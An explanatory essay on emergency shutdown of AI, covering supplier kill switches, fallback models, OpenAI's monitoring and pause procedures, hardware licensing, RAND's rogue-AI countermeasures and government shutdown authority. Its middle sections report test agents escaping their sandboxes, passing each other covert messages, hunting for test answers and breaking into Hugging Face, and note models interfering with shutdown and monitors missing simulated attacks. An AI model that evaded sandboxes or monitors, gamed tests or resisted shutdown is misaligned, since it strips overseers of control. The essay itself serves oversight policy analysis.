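Michael had justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic couldn't do this. Once Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Its bans on certain uses were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce.

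If Anthropic had discovered a dangerous fault in Claude, it could therefore only have asked the Pentagon to stop using it. Trump's June memorandum on military AI, which calls for contracts that rule out remote shutdown by suppliers, would make this arrangement standard. It protects soldiers from a supplier that changes its mind, but leaves the decision to stop using the model with the organisation that most needs it to keep running.

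The model can still refuse a task because of how its developer trained it, and this worried the Washington court. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the ruling means that ordinary safety training can count as a supply chain risk if it might deny the government a function. A company that wants defence contracts now has a reason to train its models to refuse less often, including in some cases where a refusal might have stopped a harmful use.

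### Lost revenue and the will to stop

Most AI has a commercial owner, and If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that companies won't readily switch off AI that earns them money. The decision rule shows why even a sensible company might wait too long. Suppose taking a model offline for a month costs its owner $5 billion and its customers another $5 billion, while a disaster would cost the owner $50 billion and everyone else $950 billion. Society benefits from a shutdown once the risk of disaster exceeds 1 per cent (10 ÷ 1,000), but the company benefits only once it exceeds 10 per cent (5 ÷ 50). If the risk is 5 per cent, the company would keep the model running even though society would be better off with it offline.

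A law that made the company pay for the whole disaster would lower its threshold to 0.5 per cent, but only if the company had a trillion dollars. Companies don't always follow this arithmetic. Anthropic, for example, delayed the main training of its next top model in November, although delaying a future product is easier than withdrawing one that customers already pay for.

Kulveit and colleagues think that governments could also become less willing to switch AI off. In their account, states and companies serve people fairly well today partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and consumers. If AI does more of the work, people lose this leverage, and those with the most reason to want a shutdown would have little power to get one. A company that insists on close human oversight falls behind competitors that don't. A state that gets most of its taxes from AI profits has less reason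 to listen to its citizens, and it would lose most of its tax income by switching AI off.

This argument is about a future that may be far off. By its proponents' own figures, labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long plateau would give people time to notice what they were losing, and a serious accident might make them willing to stop again while they still could. But the argument requires only that companies and governments keep choosing what is cheaper, not that AI be malicious. The Pentagon has already found it easier to change suppliers than to consider working without a model.

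### Falling back to a weaker model

Since dependence raises C, preparation that lowers it could make governments and companies readier to act. Under a proposal called safe fallback, regulators would require AI providers to prepare a weaker but more trustworthy replacement for each important use, much as hospitals have to keep back-up generators. If a provider learned that its newest model was helping hackers attack the banks it was supposed to protect, the switch would go roughly like this:

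1. The provider warns the banks and sends their requests to an older model. Engineers have already adapted the instructions to suit it.
2. The banks put extra security staff on duty, because the older model will miss more attacks.
3. Engineers find and fix the fault, and the banks return to the newer model.

Suppose a fallback cuts the cost of a shutdown from $300 billion to $60 billion. The probability of a trillion-dollar disaster needed to justify a shutdown then falls from 30 to 6 per cent. If an alarm suggests a 20 per cent risk, a government without a fallback would rationally leave the AI running and accept an expected loss of $200 billion. A government with one would shut the AI down and lose $60 billion, which is $140 billion less. If such an alarm has a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year, the fallback is worth up to $2.8 billion a year in upkeep.

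That calculation assumes the older model is safe. It may share the newer one's fault, because the same company probably trained it on similar data with similar methods. It may also run on the same computers, so switching to it wouldn't help if an attacker controls them. Ordinary software or trained staff would be more independent, but could do less of the work. Attackers might even fake evidence of a fault to make the banks switch to their weaker defence. The plan also does nothing about open-weight models that customers run themselves.

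The largest difficulty is that customers build their work around what the newest model can do. An older model may answer questions adequately and still fail at a task that takes an agent a whole day. The Pentagon had roughly comparable models to choose from and still needed seven months to switch, because a spare model is useful only after engineers have connected it to the systems the old one used. A fallback therefore has to be in place and in regular use before anyone needs it. American hospitals have to run their emergency generators for half an hour every month. AI providers could similarly move paying customers to the older model for a short period each month, but they would probably resist because customers would notice the difference.

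## What would an emergency shutdown of AI require?

A fallback model is useful only if somebody decides to switch to it in time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a warning about its own AI agents but let them run for another three weeks. It fully controlled the computers they ran on, so this was about as easy as a shutdown can be.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. The agents got round both limits by leaving one another messages in an internal store of software packages and making the store send requests to the internet for them. Then they went looking for the answers to the test, and on 11 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

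There had been several warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw an agent in late May using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who later led the security response didn't know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July the agents overloaded the package store until it crashed. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were online again.

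OpenAI stopped the tests only after another alert on 19 July. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the main model and closely related models, but OpenAI did not halt the last training and use of the main model until 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more, little-used version. If a company needs ten days to find every running version of a model on its own computers, governments should be wary of early reports that a much wider shutdown is complete.

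### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since changed its procedure for stopping a model:

1. A monitoring system reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and looks for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get round security.
2. The system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most serious alerts page people at any hour, and those people may end the experiment at once.
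3. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

On 27 June the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but the new rule would have required them to have a reason to continue. An hour would probably have been fast enough in July, since the agents took about a day to go from finding publicly exposed Hugging Face login credentials to running commands on the company's servers.

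The rule covers tests and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the newer Astra, it covers all use with tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

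None of this helps if the monitor misses the problem. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company made that judgement afterwards, when it knew what to look for. In a test with 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's own monitor had ten tries at each. It missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. It caught the other 12 at least once but not always, so a single try would catch between 23 and 47 per cent of the attacks on average. The figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model, and the test used attacks designed to be hard to spot.

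OpenAI is also still building some of its shutdown controls. In August it was working on a tool that could halt every test of a given type across the company, and on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

### What the pauses left running

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in its research clusters for any work in which they could run code. In August it announced it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs and tests continued, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. OpenAI paused training again in September, which suggests two weeks had not been enough.

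Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety work. Anthropic, which also had very capable models, said it did not need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two companies facing similar risks could thus reach opposite decisions without needing outside approval.

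The pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work while its competitors carry on. They are much weaker evidence that it could switch off a service people depend on, because customers could keep using the company's existing products throughout. OpenAI also chose when to resume the work it had paused.

### Chips that need a licence

OpenAI's procedure can't stop a model that somebody else is running. In 2024 the think tank CNAS proposed putting the stop into the hardware instead, with AI chips that work only while they have valid authorisation. Such a system could work like this:

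1. The manufacturer builds a small protected circuit into each chip, with a unique identity and a way to check digital signatures.
2. A licensing body sends the chip a signed licence that is valid for a limited time.
3. The circuit checks the signature and the date, and the chip runs normally.
4. If the licence runs out and no new one arrives, the chip stops or slows to a crawl.

To shut down a data centre, the licensing body would stop renewing its licences. The length of the licences determines how fast this works. If they last 30 days and expire on different dates, half the chips would still be running after 15 days. With one-day licences, every chip would stop within a day, but a day-long fault at the licensing body would also stop every chip, including those used by hospitals. Designers face the same choice with a drone that must hold fire when it loses contact.

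Some of the technology exists. Phones and games consoles refuse to run software without a valid signature. But according to Axios, CNAS thinks current versions would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. A chip's owner can take the chip to a laboratory and look for a way past the check with no time limit.

Licensing would do little about chips that companies have already bought. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and from now on every new chip needs a licence. After three years only one chip in eight would be unlicensed. But those would be all the chips that existed when the rule began, and the ones that hadn't worn out could still do as much work as before.

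An open-weight model could run on any of those older chips, or on new ones from a country without licensing. Small models don't need data-centre chips, as the $249 computers in Russian drones show. Developers can't recall a published model, and they may not know who has modified it. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that this also makes problems with open models harder to detect.

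Even where the licence works, it stops the whole chip and everything running on it. CNAS accepts that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate. Armies would be the hardest to persuade, because a foreign licensing body could switch off their computers during a war.

### A nuclear pulse from space

If a rogue AI had already spread around the world, a government might consider much more drastic measures. In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. He assumed an AI that could survive without people to maintain its hardware and was about to cause a catastrophe. No known AI system is like this, so his results apply to an extreme case.

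One measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion creates a very short electromagnetic pulse, and wires on the ground pick it up like aerials. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a wire one centimetre long can pick up 500 volts, which may destroy a small component.

But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field about tenfold, so the same wire inside it would pick up only 50 volts. Large computing centres may be shielded about this well, whereas power lines are long and exposed. The pulse might therefore wreck the electricity grid but leave the AI's computers working. Losing the grid would stop many data centres once their generators ran out of fuel, but it would also stop hospitals and water pumps.

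One nuclear explosion produces a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake these for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If the authorities know which data centres the AI is using, they would do better to cut the power to them.

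### Switching off the internet

Closing the internet would be meant to stop a rogue AI from copying itself to new computers and coordinating the copies it already has. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

| Target | Effect on people | Why the AI might carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The routes that the largest network companies announce to one another | Most of the internet becomes unreachable | It might find other routes through smaller networks |
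| The root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Most names stop working after about a day | It can use the numerical addresses directly |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | Traffic slows, and some regions may lose contact | Satellites and private cables remain |

The United States would have the best chance of shutting down the root servers, because nine of the twelve organisations that run them are based there and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But this method would hinder a capable AI the least, since website names exist for people's convenience. Most of the large network companies are probably outside the United States. The physical connections include more than a thousand exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of cables would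 probably disrupt most traffic, but not all of it.

Vermeer thinks attacks on internet routing or domain names might work for a while, but that cutting every physical connection is practically impossible. Any of these measures would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete its copies, coordinating without the internet while payments, emergency services and much else were failing.

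### Sending AI after AI

The remaining option is to release software against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

He considers such tools more promising than the pulse or an internet shutdown, but highly speculative. A hunter may be too slow to win if it has to wait for people's approval, but it could become a second rogue AI if it acts without it. Its one real advantage would be that its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI had to steal computing power. Vermin could carry a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find and use it first.

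The Hugging Face attack, eight months after Vermeer's paper, makes the idea look both more feasible and more dangerous. It showed that AI agents can find unknown flaws and spread through other people's servers, but also how badly they can behave as a group. In the records OpenAI published, one agent complained that another had ignored its requests to pause. A different agent stopped because it doubted it was allowed to attack Hugging Face, and a fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

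Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis matters most. His case is strongest against the pulse and the internet shutdown, where the obstacles are well known. His case against a hunter is more of a guess, because nobody has tried one yet.

### RAND's robot insurgency

RAND has also tested how officials might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts. They played the senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president.

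As the game opened, a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had done it and were now taking over factories around the world.

The players' preferred response depended mostly on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for war over Taiwan if China had attacked, but if a rogue AI had, they wanted China's help at once to close networks. They could hardly do both, and a wrong guess might have started a war with China when they needed its help. A few measures made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be infected.

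Most players wanted to switch things off but didn't know which things or how. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, and they thought the government could do little to shut down robots and vehicles that private companies had made, often abroad. Some wanted physical switches built into these machines, in case the attacker controlled the software. One group pointed out that the AI might also have compromised the phone and computer networks they would need to give the orders. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would smash equipment needed to end the crisis.

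An exercise like this can't predict what a real president would do. The designers also chose to emphasise loss of control, and after a week they told the players who the attacker was. That delay was plausible, though. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, and didn't find evidence that its own model was the attacker until 20 July.

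### Circuit breakers and escalation

The players had not agreed on when a malfunction becomes an emergency. Somani and colleagues found that real companies' safety frameworks also differ on when to escalate a problem, and that there is no clear threshold for an emergency response. Governments also depend largely on developers' own tests and monitoring for warning. The report's recommendations include regular drills and a legal duty to report incidents. OpenAI's 30-minute rule sets a threshold inside one company, but not for calling the government.

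In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for responding after an alarm is raised. It separates incidents in which an AI deliberately resists people from accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for anyone to intervene. The plan calls for automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, in accidents, and for people to decide on each further step when an AI resists.

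| Severity | If the AI resists | If it is an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Closing networks, cutting off computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and factories despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns across several countries |

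The Hugging Face attack would be hard to classify this way, though the distinction makes sense in theory. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to escape from people, so the attack looks like an accident. Gruetzemacher expects an accident to end once somebody breaks the connections that caused it. OpenAI did break them when it rebuilt the package store, but the agents restored them almost immediately. He admits that the two types can overlap. In an emergency, it would be safer to assume that the AI will adapt.

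He also distinguishes containing an AI from removing it. If people reconnect the networks while a dormant copy survives, they could face the same problem again. Checking that no copies remain could therefore take much longer than the shutdown itself.

Gruetzemacher puts much of his hope in resilience, which means preparing society for the shutdown as well as for the AI. Reserves of food and medicine and a sturdier power supply would make an emergency shutdown less harmful, so leaders would be more willing to order one. He also wants energy infrastructure to have manual switches that software cannot override. These measures would also help against storms and ordinary cyberattacks, which makes them easier to justify than a pause in AI development. But making a large shutdown survivable would cost far more than installing a circuit breaker, and he may underestimate how hard it is to get funding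 to prepare for a disaster that has never happened.

### Who may order a shutdown?

The American government has already forced an emergency shutdown of AI. On Friday 12 June 2026, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m. to give the company 90 minutes to take them down because of a "national security threat" that it didn't explain. Anthropic kept the models online.

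At 5.21 p.m. the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it had to cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* calls this the first time the federal government had stepped in to switch off a leading AI system already on the market.

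The legal basis is uncertain, partly because the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it. Rozenshtein thinks the government most likely relied on export control law, which allows the Commerce Department to demand a licence by letter with immediate effect. That law fits best when someone sends model weights abroad, but Anthropic's customers never received the weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software online. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to such use, which suggests that many members thought it didn't already apply.

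Export law is also an odd tool for an emergency shutdown, because it depends on who has access to a model and not on how dangerous the model is. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that involved no customers. An order barring foreign access could have kept some of OpenAI's researchers from using the model while their American colleagues kept running it.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said that the tester had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. No independent body had to settle the question before the shutdown. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Days before the letter, Amodei himself had called for the government to have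 the power to block dangerous models after a third-party assessment.

No comparable authority exists for the whole world. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto them.

### If a rival state refuses

If a rogue AI had copies in several countries, a partial shutdown might only delay it. Suppose the number of copies doubles every day as long as the AI can find computers to run on. If the cooperating states delete 99 per cent of them, the rest will grow back to the original number in about a week (2⁶·⁶ ≈ 100). If they delete 99.99 per cent, it will take about two weeks. The states could use that time to fix the flaws that let the AI in, but they couldn't safely go back to normal while it was still spreading in a country that had refused to act.

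They could try to cut themselves off from that country. Vermeer thinks the American government might be able to isolate the United States by controlling the large network companies based there. This would be easier than shutting down the whole internet, but it would not affect copies of the AI already inside the United States, and it would also cut the country off from its allies.

The alternative, as Gruetzemacher notes, is to violate the other state's sovereignty. A missile strike on a nuclear power's data centre carries the same danger of escalation as it does when states threaten sabotage to deter one another. A cyberattack is less drastic, but the rival might take it for the start of a war, particularly if the rival didn't believe that an AI had gone rogue.

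Beijing would have some reason to doubt a warning from Washington that China must close its data centres at once, because a trick to cripple Chinese AI would look the same. Washington would have similar reason to doubt such a warning from Beijing. The players in all four RAND exercises wanted a back channel to China that both sides had used before the crisis. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could become one if they practise using it.

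China could more easily agree to find and delete a rogue model than to switch off its AI. The United States could send a digital fingerprint of the model's file, and Chinese engineers could search their own data centres for it without letting any foreigner in. They would also have to look for suspicious behaviour, because an AI that altered its own weights would no longer match the fingerprint. China would want a rogue AI off its computers whatever it thought of the United States, and it could delete one without giving up any of its own models.
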